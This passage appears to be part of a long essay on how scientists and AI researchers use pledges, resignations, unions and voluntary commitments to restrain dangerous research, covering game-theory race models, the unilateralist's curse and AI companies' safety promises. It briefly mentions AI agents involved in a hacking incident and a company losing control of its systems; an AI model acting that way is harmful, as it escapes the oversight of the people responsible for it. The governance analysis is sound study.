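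Scientists at industrial and government laboratories seldom controlled where their funding came from, so for some of them the pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign. About a dozen scientists therefore sponsored a separate letter for laboratory staff, which asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research but did not commit the signers to anything. Employees of AI companies are in a similar position, and most of them have made the same choice.

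### Four texts by AI researchers

In 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Signers promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. Google DeepMind and its three founders signed. Like the SDI boycott, the pledge is self-binding, but it is harder to check because weapons work is often secret, while grants are public. "Support" could also cover anything from writing targeting software to selling a general-purpose model to an army.

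In a 2023 open letter, the same institute asked every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months and in a way that outsiders could verify. The signers promised nothing themselves, and no leading AI company agreed to the pause. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, therefore broke no promise when he announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

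In 2024, more than 100 scientists who use AI to design proteins published a set of voluntary commitments. Some were too broad to test, such as avoiding research likely to do more harm than good, but the signers also made a precise promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. A designed protein is only a computer file until somebody makes the DNA for it, so screening catches a dangerous design before it becomes physical. A university could check the promise from its purchase records. The promise was also easy to keep because many large suppliers already screened their orders.

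The fourth text, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July 2026 with the signatures of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. It seems to be the appeal that Fudenberg and Koh describe, though they give a later, higher count of signatories. The signers warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance methods for controlling the pace of that automation, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

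| Text | Does it bind the signers? | Could an outsider check the act? | Known breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 autonomous weapons pledge | Yes | Partly; weapons work is often secret | None established |
| 2023 letter on a six-month pause | No | Yes, but the act was for laboratories, not signers | None possible; the laboratories did not pause |
| 2024 protein design commitments | Yes | Yes for DNA purchases, hardly for the rest | None publicly known |
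| 2026 *Pacing the Frontier* | No | No; the request is to a government | None possible |

The absence of recorded violations in the last column means little, because two of the texts are only appeals and neither of the two actual pledges assigns anyone to investigate complaints.

Some people who signed the 2026 statement could have promised more because they have a large say in their company's pace, whereas a junior engineer can do little about it except appeal to somebody else. These signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their answer, given in the statement, is that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

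John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a better reason for signing. He thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate. If the race is a stag hunt, where companies mainly need reassurance about each other, it helps them to learn that rivals' senior staff are worried. Schulman also wanted laboratories to start designing mechanisms for coordinating voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

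### Resigning in public

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon went further than signing a pledge and resigned from Anthropic, after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that he was leaving the industry.

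*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes Coxon's argument that the companies' safety work is too weak for the pressure it faces, though he did not call it fake. His colleagues see the danger and continue because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not make this decision alone.

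The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger, who stayed in his job, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and superintelligence is AI much smarter than any human.

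Public attention to AI risk surged over the following days, partly because company chief executives called for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*. Another resignation may not have the same effect, since researchers had quit over safety before without much notice. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the reaction to timing, as a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and a run of scientific breakthroughs had already made people uneasy.

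Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that there will be no political will to restrain AI while outsiders cannot see what the companies are doing. An AI company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. At METR he can work on this problem, so safety research kept his skills when Anthropic lost them.

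In October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an appeal to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He granted that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders and said he did not judge those who stay. But he thought safety teams were failing to slow the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He suggested they join his nonprofit LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. It had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany and needed staff. Bengio therefore has an interest in recruiting these researchers, though he founded LawZero because of the worries he describes.

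### Changing a company from inside

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes how he fought Google's AI deal with the Pentagon from within before he resigned. He wrote a framework of red lines and oversight for government contracts, asked experts in military and surveillance law to review it, and took his case to senior managers. By his account, they insisted that Google would not give in, nobody evaluated his framework, and the company then quietly signed. He concluded that powerful people and institutions had broken their promises on AI ethics under pressure.

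Sofia Liguori, another DeepMind researcher, resigned because she thought its military contracts lacked the necessary human oversight of the automated "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. DeepMind signed the 2018 pledge, which it would breach if it knowingly helped to build a weapon that chooses and attacks targets by itself. A contract without adequate safeguards might permit that, but does not prove that it has happened. A system that proposes a target for an officer to approve in a few seconds would probably fall outside the pledge, even if the officer's approval meant little.

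Liguori had also taken part in a union drive at DeepMind's London office. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) reported on December 1 that a vote was coming soon and that a union would negotiate for 1,200 employees if more of them voted yes than no. The organizers want a contract that lets employees refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, especially work on technology for automated killing or surveillance. Much of the drive grew out of concern about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza.

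Such a right would solve the problem faced by laboratory scientists in 1986, who could not refuse SDI money without risking their jobs. It would also be easier to enforce than a pledge, because an employee punished for refusing could point to a contract. It would not necessarily stop a project, since the company could give the work to someone else unless so many people refused that no qualified team was left.

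DeepMind's lawyers argue that employees may negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts they work on. If the lawyers are correct, the organizers could win the vote and still not get the right they most want. The staff do have some bargaining power. They told Steinhorn that their skills are hard to replace and that the company worries about losing people. After Liguori published an employment agreement that barred DeepMind researchers for life from disparaging the company, DeepMind began looking at ways to amend the clause in existing contracts. This modest concession came after a resignation, while Turner's appeals from inside the company had not changed the Pentagon deal.

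### The argument over leaving or staying

*Against SURA*, an autumn 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes the best-known case for staying. SURA, his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", refers to the view that companies and countries worried about AI should stop building it whatever their rivals do, and that worried employees should quit whether they work on making AI more capable or safe.

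Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it unlikely. Without a pause, his best hope is that the more careful companies lead the race. When AI is about to become dangerous, they could stop, use their lead to work on safety, and release a safer system just before less careful rivals catch up. The leading companies will be less likely to do this if the people who care most about safety have left by then. Benton describes the same fear among his former colleagues, who expect that if their companies stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place".

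Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan is in practice the same as the cruder plan of racing to dominate everyone else. Both assume that "we are the good guys" and should therefore get powerful AI first. He would judge a rule by what happens if everybody follows it. Since nearly everyone trusts themselves, a rule that people who trust themselves should race will produce a race. This is a good objection to the plan as a general policy, but a weaker one for a single employee deciding what to do in a race already under way.

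Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well not happen and that people should prepare for that case. He doubts that departures harm those preparations much, and thinks reasonable ones might even help by raising the alarm. Irving (2026) objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacks a weak version of stopping. A company could halt its capability research, move those researchers to alignment and product work, and resume if no rival followed. This would let its employees stop the dangerous work without leaving.

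Much of this dispute depends on how easily a company can replace someone, which differs from job to job. A person who makes models more capable mainly contributes skill. If the company can quickly hire someone equally skilled, leaving hardly slows it, but staying does little for safety either. Leaving slows the company more when the skill is scarce. Worrying that a less conscientious person would take over is therefore a poor reason to stay in a job like Coxon's, unless the person also has a say in how the company behaves. It is a much better reason for someone like Hubinger, because a safety researcher's judgment and willingness to object are a large part of the work.

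The organizers of the SDI boycott collected thousands of signatures but could not create a shortage of researchers, because there were ten proposals for every grant. Far fewer people can build the most capable AI models, if the DeepMind staff are right about their value. Even so, a few resignations spread over several large companies probably do very little harm to each one.

There is better evidence that departures affect legitimacy. Coxon's warning reached far more people than most technical warnings do, partly because he resigned to make it. Hubinger's reply made the warning harder to dismiss because he was still at Anthropic and responsible for the work in question. If everyone who shared Coxon's fears had already left, no one inside the company could have confirmed them.

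Bengio worries that staying changes people. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who have accepted that the race is happening and just try to make their own work as safe as they can. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to solve alignment suggests that years of effort by committed staff have not been enough, although it does not show how much worse things would be without them. Accounts such as Turner's also give a skewed picture, because people who fail to change a company are more likely to leave and write about it, while someone who quietly talks a manager out of a bad decision may never be able to say so.

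Researchers may also lose their leverage. The DeepMind organizers want a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, researchers who refuse to work will slow a company less and less as the work becomes more dangerous.

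## Why researchers keep or break a pledge

The missile-defense boycott could not create a shortage because too many scientists ignored it. A halt on a dangerous experiment is more fragile, since a single laboratory can end it. Suppose that 20 laboratories agree to a halt, and that each has a 5 percent chance of breaking it whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the chance of at least one breach is about 64 percent, even though each laboratory is very likely to keep its word.

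### More laboratories, more breaches

The table gives the chance of at least one breach for different numbers of laboratories and different levels of reliability.

| Laboratories | Each has a 1% chance of a breach | 5% | 15.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 16% |
| 4 | 4% | 19% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 82% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 97% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | over 99% |

With 20 laboratories, the overall chance of a breach falls to 5 percent only if each laboratory's own chance is about 0.26 percent. Few fields can expect their members to be that reliable, so a pledge is much more likely to hold when few laboratories can do the experiment.

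The calculation makes the strong assumption that the laboratories decide independently. Scientists in one field read the same risk assessments and hear the same rumors. Suppose that one time in ten, a rumor of a rival's breakthrough gives every laboratory a 50 percent chance of breaking the halt, and that otherwise none is tempted. Each laboratory still has a 5 percent chance overall of breaking it, but the chance of at least one breach falls from 64 percent to about 10 percent. When breaches do occur, they are worse, because about ten laboratories break the halt together.

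The average risk can also be 5 percent when 19 laboratories would never break the halt and one certainly will, which makes a breach certain. The birth of He Jiankui's edited babies looks more like the result of one determined person than of 20 laboratories equally likely to break the halt.

Laboratories also react to each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports on 338 people who played the race game in pairs. Players were more likely to choose the careless option after their opponent had just done so, and those who had fallen behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. Raising the maximum risk of losing the prize from 60 to 90 percent made no measurable difference, and neither did a player's general attitude to risk. The researchers looked for the effect of the opponent's behavior only after their planned hypotheses had failed,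 so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it heavily. If the effect is real, a first breach makes a second more likely, so a field has a strong reason to deal with the first one quickly and in public.

### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse can break a halt even when no one acts out of greed or ambition. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model it in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, a proposed action has a true value, which is negative if the action would do more harm than good. Each member of a group estimates this value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive.

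If each scientist has a chance p of wrongly seeing a harmful action as beneficial, the chance that at least one of N scientists does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the formula used for the 20 laboratories, except that p is now the chance of an honest mistake rather than a broken promise. Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the scientists' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each scientist then has a 15.9 percent chance of making this mistake. The chance that at least one of them acts is about 50 percent with four scientists and 97 percent with 20.

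The estimates in this model are correct on average, but the group goes wrong because the most optimistic estimate determines what happens, and the highest of 20 guesses is usually further from the truth than the highest of four. Auction bidders face the same problem, since the winner is often the one who overestimated the prize the most. Bostrom and colleagues' clearest real example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they became the country's most hated pest.

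To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They describe three ways to follow it.

Members can share their evidence and reasoning, though this takes time, may spread dangerous information and often leaves them still disagreeing. They can also correct for their own optimism by asking, before they act, what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has considered it and declined. In one version of the model, a lone scientist should act on any positive estimate of the action's value, but each of two scientists should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for an estimate above 1. Few people could do this calculation for a real experiment, because they would have to know how many others are considering it and how wrong those others tend to be.

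The third way is for members to follow the group's decision, even if they still think it is mistaken. In the model, with five scientists and the same numbers as before, the chance that at least one wrongly acts alone is 58 percent, while the chance that a majority wrongly votes in favor is about 3 percent. Bostrom and colleagues cite the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA experiments as a case in which scientists deferred to the group, although that group decided by consensus rather than by majority vote.

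A vote also needs a list of voters. Bostrom and colleagues start with those who are able to carry out the action, but they see problems with that list. People who thought the action was a bad idea may never have developed the means to do it, so the vote would favor enthusiasts. For example, the biologists who gave up their plans for mirror cells could lose their vote on mirror cells. Millions of people who would suffer the consequences would also have no vote. Following national law creates the same problem between countries, since the country with the most favorable view of the experiment will allow it.

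### Deference can silence people who are right

The principle would have stopped some people whom many now admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought nobody should. If he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case and reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that Ellsberg could have counted the views of the wider public. The second reply is rather weak, because the public could not have an opinion on documents it had never seen.

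The curse may also be smaller in practice than in the model. A blog post, *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), suggests that people already conform more than they should when deciding alone, which might cancel out the curse without any new principle. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this may have been roughly true when scholars deferred to the Church, but they think little of that caution remains in modern science, which rewards being original and first. Two forum posts go further. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone in general, and *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to the idea that the curse affects any set of agents, however well they reason.

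The cases in biology suggest that researchers in a field can be too bold in their experiments and too timid in their criticism. He Jiankui created gene-edited babies despite a broad consensus against it, and the scientists who knew about the pregnancy did not tell the public. Deferring to the group makes sense for an experiment that could harm people everywhere. It makes much less sense for a warning, because a false alarm usually does far less harm than an epidemic and a group cannot judge well if its dissenters stay silent. Deferring also makes sense for disclosures that are themselves dangerous, such as the recipe for a contagious virus.

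### A model of commitment and punishment

Competing for a prize gives people reasons to break a promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers who each choose SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. A developer that chooses SAFE gives up 1 point and moves forward one step, while one that chooses UNSAFE gives up nothing and moves 1.5 steps. The developers share 4 points of income per round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish about 100 steps wins 10,000 points, which they split if they tie. An UNSAFE developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

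If UNSAFE development carries a 50 percent chance of disaster, two SAFE developers each earn an average of 51 points per round over the race. Two UNSAFE developers would each earn 77 because they finish sooner, but the risk cuts this to 38.5. An UNSAFE developer facing a SAFE one wins the whole prize unless disaster strikes, so it expects 76.2 points, while the SAFE developer gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Han and colleagues call the range of risks that produces it the dilemma zone, which runs from about 33 percent to about 78 percent with these numbers. At higher risks SAFE spreads without any help, and at lower risks both developers are better off choosing UNSAFE.

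The model then adds a stage before the race, in which each developer can offer to commit to SAFE. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and it slightly reduces each one's payoff. A developer may refuse, and one that does is not punished for being careless. This gives five strategies.

| Strategy | Offers to commit? | What it does in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | SAFE if the other also commits, otherwise UNSAFE; punishes a partner who cheats |
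| Non-punishing partner | Yes | The same, but leaves punishment to others |
| Cheat | Yes | Always UNSAFE |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always UNSAFE |
| Careful outsider | No | Always SAFE |

Punishing a cheat slows the punisher too. When the punisher loses only a little speed, a careful developer drops from speed 1 to 0.7 and cuts the cheat from 1.5 to 0.5, so the punisher is now faster. When the punisher loses a lot, it stops completely while the cheat still moves at 0.5. Partners who don't punish exploit this, because they benefit from having few cheats without slowing themselves down. In another version, an outside institution such as the European Union or the United Nations does the punishing, so no developer has to give up speed to do it.

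Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better. At low risk, open risk-takers take over. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, punishers take over and most play is SAFE. At higher risk, the careful outsiders dominate. If punishment is inefficient, some cheats survive.

They compare these results with a world in which nobody can opt out and every careless act may bring punishment. When punishment is effective and takes little from the punisher, developers in that world are more cautious at low risk than is good for them. When punishment takes a lot from the punisher, they act carelessly more often in the dilemma zone than developers who can make voluntary commitments. The right to refuse makes developers safer because a punisher who meets a refusal stops being careful too, so an open risk-taker gains no advantage over it, while two punishers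 who meet benefit from each other's care. The offer to commit sorts the developers before any of them takes on the burden of being careful.

Commitment therefore raises safety in the model under fairly specific conditions. The risk must fall in the dilemma zone, where developers want mutual care but are tempted to cheat. A developer must be able to make its own care conditional on the other's promise. The penalty for breaking the promise must also be large relative to the burden on the punisher. Punishment by an institution gives similar results, and a weaker penalty improves safety less in the dilemma zone.

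### What the model leaves out

This model assumes that a disaster harms only the careless developer. When Han and colleagues say that risk-taking is best for everyone at low risk, they mean best for the developers. At a 30 percent chance of disaster, two careless developers earn only about 6 percent more than two careful ones, so even modest damage to outsiders would make carelessness the worse choice for society. The model is therefore a poor argument against binding rules for technologies that could kill people other than the developers. The assumption also means that a careful developer loses nothing from its rival's accident. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one disaster ruins everybody, which gives firms an extra motive to hold back.

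The commitments are also between two parties, and Han and colleagues leave larger groups to later work. In a version of the race without commitments, they found that the range of conditions in which developers choose to be careful disappears as the number of racers grows. This is probably because ten careful developers each expect a tenth of the prize, while a single careless one could win all of it.

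Players in the model can easily see a breach and tell whether an act was safe, but real companies argue about both. The simulated players also meet at random and copy those who succeed, while real companies are few, plan ahead and face the same rivals for years. The model helps show why a promise backed by punishment can work and why it matters how much the punisher loses by punishing, but its percentages don't describe any actual industry.

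### Pledges that take effect when enough others sign

The commitment in that model is a conditional pledge, which binds the signers only once enough others have signed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the reason for such conditions in AI, which is that everyone else continues if only the cautious stop.

In an example with ten laboratories, each one that pauses gives up 3 units of value but makes all ten safer by an amount worth 1 unit to each. A laboratory that pauses alone loses 2 units overall, while if all ten pause, each gains 7. An ordinary pledge may never get started, because the first signer expects a loss. The table shows what a laboratory gets from signing or staying out when the pledge takes effect only after six have signed.

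| Other laboratories that sign | It signs | It stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |

Signing early is now safe, because the pledge takes effect only once six laboratories have signed. The sixth laboratory gains by signing, since its payoff rises from 0 to 3. But a laboratory that expects six others to sign does better by staying out and benefiting from the safety they pay for, so this pledge may well stop at six signers.

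A threshold of ten removes that temptation because every signature is necessary, but it also lets any one laboratory block the whole agreement. If each laboratory has an independent 95 percent chance of signing, all ten sign only about 60 percent of the time, while at least eight sign almost 99 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call the person who blocks such an agreement a spoiler, and treat spoiling as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic member decides. Their example is treaties that every signatory must ratify.

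The threshold also affects whether signers keep their pledge. With a threshold of six, if exactly six laboratories have signed and the pledge lapses when one leaves, the gain of the laboratory that leaves falls from 3 to 0. If all ten have signed, a laboratory that leaves raises its gain from 7 to 9, so the signers need some other reason to stay.

This approach suits dangers that grow with each participant, such as a race that each company speeds up. It helps little when a single experiment could do all the harm, because one laboratory could still run that experiment even if all the others held back.

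The number of signatures is also a crude measure when some signers matter more than others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats the United States and China as essential and predicts that together they could bring in nearly all other states.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a plan with both unconditional and conditional steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, whatever its rivals do. A second step, limiting the speed of AI progress, depends on the other companies in democratic countries, and a third depends on governments, including authoritarian ones. He notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals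 found rare agreement on safety* that the companies could in principle slow down whenever they liked, but the leaders' proposals rely on their doing it together.

People can sincerely attach a condition to a pledge and still benefit from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. A common limit that preserves the current order burdens the leader less than the rest. Anyone who expects the condition to fail can also make a conditional promise without expecting to have to act on it. Outsiders can take such a promise more seriously if it specifies which rivals must join, what limit would then apply and who decides whether the condition has been met.

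### Seeing a breach

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. That belief depends on how much the actor expects to lose by breaking the commitment, given the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty. If outsiders discover one breach in five, the penalty must be more than five times what a laboratory would gain from a breach to deter it. Even much larger NIH penalties for recombinant DNA breaches would have deterred few people who expected no inspection.

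In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. This is a particular problem in AI because a company can use an AI system internally long before releasing it. Amodei wants his evaluators to give outsiders a view of this internal work. They would check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November they had begun work at Anthropic. Their presence makes a breach there easier to notice, but Anthropic learns nothing from it about companies that have not admitted evaluators.

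Even a good inspector cannot hold a company to a vaguely worded pledge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on whether they promise to halt development if their safeguards prove inadequate. The best four scored 50 percent and the other eight 25 percent or less. xAI, for instance, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if certain risks arose, so it could leave every system running without breaking its promise.

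Some proposals try to make backing out impossible. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a scheme in which countries hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them can halt development by withholding its key. This would be far quicker than sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also let any key holder obstruct the others, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the ability to make credible commitments can enable extortion as well as cooperation.

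### What a reputation is worth

Scientists in a small field need their colleagues for jobs, grants and invitations, so a bad reputation can hurt their careers. AI companies need recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the effect but suspects some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters. He also thinks even the best company's standards are far too low, in which case copying them would not make the industry safe.

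Reputation matters most to those who expect to need it for a long time. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms which care more about future profits sustain restraint more easily. A company that expects the race to be over in two years has much less to lose from a bad reputation afterward. Finke similarly argues that a country's reputation for keeping agreements is especially valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with those without it, though nobody knows whether they will.

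### Funders and journals

A shared funder reduces the number of independent decisions about whether a dangerous experiment goes ahead. If 20 laboratories all depend on one funder, and that funder has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving the experiment, the chance that it gets funded is 5 percent, compared with 64 percent if each laboratory decided separately with the same error rate. With five funders who decide separately, the chance rises to about 23 percent, since a scientist refused by one can ask the next. The NIH and the National Science Foundation had this advantage in the 1970s, but no funder has it over embryo editing companies with private investors.

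Journals can discourage scientists from breaking a halt to be first by refusing to publish the results. After two studies that some people thought could help the makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused. The agreement had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may have helped. This approach deters only scientists who want to publish, and journals can refuse a paper only after the experiment, when any leak has already happened. Every important journal also has to join, or authors will send the paper to one that has not.

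Han and colleagues say that insurers and government programs against deceptive business practices can also enforce a voluntary rule indirectly. These outside enforcers matter more in AI, where the largest companies fund their own research and can release a model without a journal editor's approval. A government agency could treat a broken safety promise as deceiving the customers who relied on it. That gives companies a reason to keep the promises they have made, but also to promise less.

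## What AI companies promise and spend on safety without being compelled

How much a funding mandate would add depends on what companies already do, but no leading AI company seems to publish the share of its staff, money or compute that goes to safety in a form outsiders could compare with a rival's. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gave no number and included public information and advocacy for regulation as well as research. Laboratories in Gan's model use 5 percent of their compute for safety, but that figure is part of a scenario. The closest figure to a measured share comes from leaks about one team at OpenAI and predates 2025.

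The share of a company's staff who work on safety depends heavily on what counts as safety work. A company with 1,000 technical staff might have 30 who study how to control future systems, 70 who test models for dangerous abilities, and 150 who make products more reliable and block misuse. It could truthfully report that 3, 10 or 25 percent of its technical staff work on safety. Safety's share of compute similarly depends on which total is used. If 60 percent of a company's compute goes to serving customers and the rest to research, safety teams that use 10 percent of research compute use 4 percent of the total.

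Companies also prefer to keep such numbers private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute among commercially sensitive information. That is a good reason to withhold totals, but a rival would learn much less from a percentage alone.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI once promised a specific share of its computing power to safety research. On July 5, 2023, it announced a team called Superalignment, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) quotes the company as saying it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort".

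The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. The schedule was also unclear. According to a source in Kahn's (2024) *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, nobody ever explained whether the team would get 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. The company could also have given it 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

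Six people familiar with the team told Kahn in May 2024 that it had never received close to 20 percent. The company's quarterly budgets gave it far less, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity between budgets. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That share was still acceptable for a first year on the most lenient reading of the promise.

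Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team of about 25 before reaching the later years of its pledge, moving the members to other work. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, at least eight more researchers had left, including the co-founder John Schulman (Fortune, 2024).

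OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied publicly to Leike that they wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop between safety and capabilities. Such testing is also safety research, but it differs from the work the company had promised to fund. The team had published some of that promised work, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but it lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas.

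Most of Kahn's sources thought the compute shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, failed to remove him, and lost his influence. One said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, the team had to negotiate internally for compute despite the company's promise.

Outsiders learned of all this only because insiders talked anonymously. The insiders feared for their jobs or their equity, since OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the equity of former employees who criticized it. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that the company had never used it, and that he was having it fixed.

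### Scores for the White House commitments

Fifteen AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and advancing safety research. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, and two researchers independently answered each one for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 75.6 percent of the answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

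The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Apple, which had signed only about five months before the cutoff, came last with 13.3.

Every company reported what its models can do, which buyers want to know anyway. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. Eleven scored zero, and the average was about 17 percent. Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9 percent, but if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, the average could be no higher than 20.8 percent.

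A low score may mean only that a company did not disclose what it does. It might protect its model weights well but prefer not to describe how. Other scores are probably too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The question about safety research is yes-or-no, like the others, so it cannot distinguish a company that does a little from one that does a lot.

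The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fit the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did because of it.

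### A pledge without penalties in the chemical industry

Measuring the effect of a pledge requires comparing firms that made it with similar firms that did not, and the chemical industry allows such a comparison. American chemical companies launched a program called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. In the early years, members did not need outside certification that they complied, and the association had no explicit penalties for those that didn't.

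King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members of the chemical industry's self-regulation program were reducing their toxic emissions more slowly than other chemical firms. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, accounted for differences between the firms that join and those that don't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent on average compared with similar plants outside the program. One plausible explanation is that members gained a good reputation whether or not they changed their behavior, and perhaps felt less pressure afterward.

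The record of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, is a warning about AI pledges, though there are fewer AI companies than chemical companies and the public watches each of them more closely. Researchers could compare members with nonmembers because a federal law made chemical plants report their toxic releases whether or not they belonged to the program. Nobody can make the same comparison for AI safety spending until companies have to report it.

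### The voluntary steps of 2026

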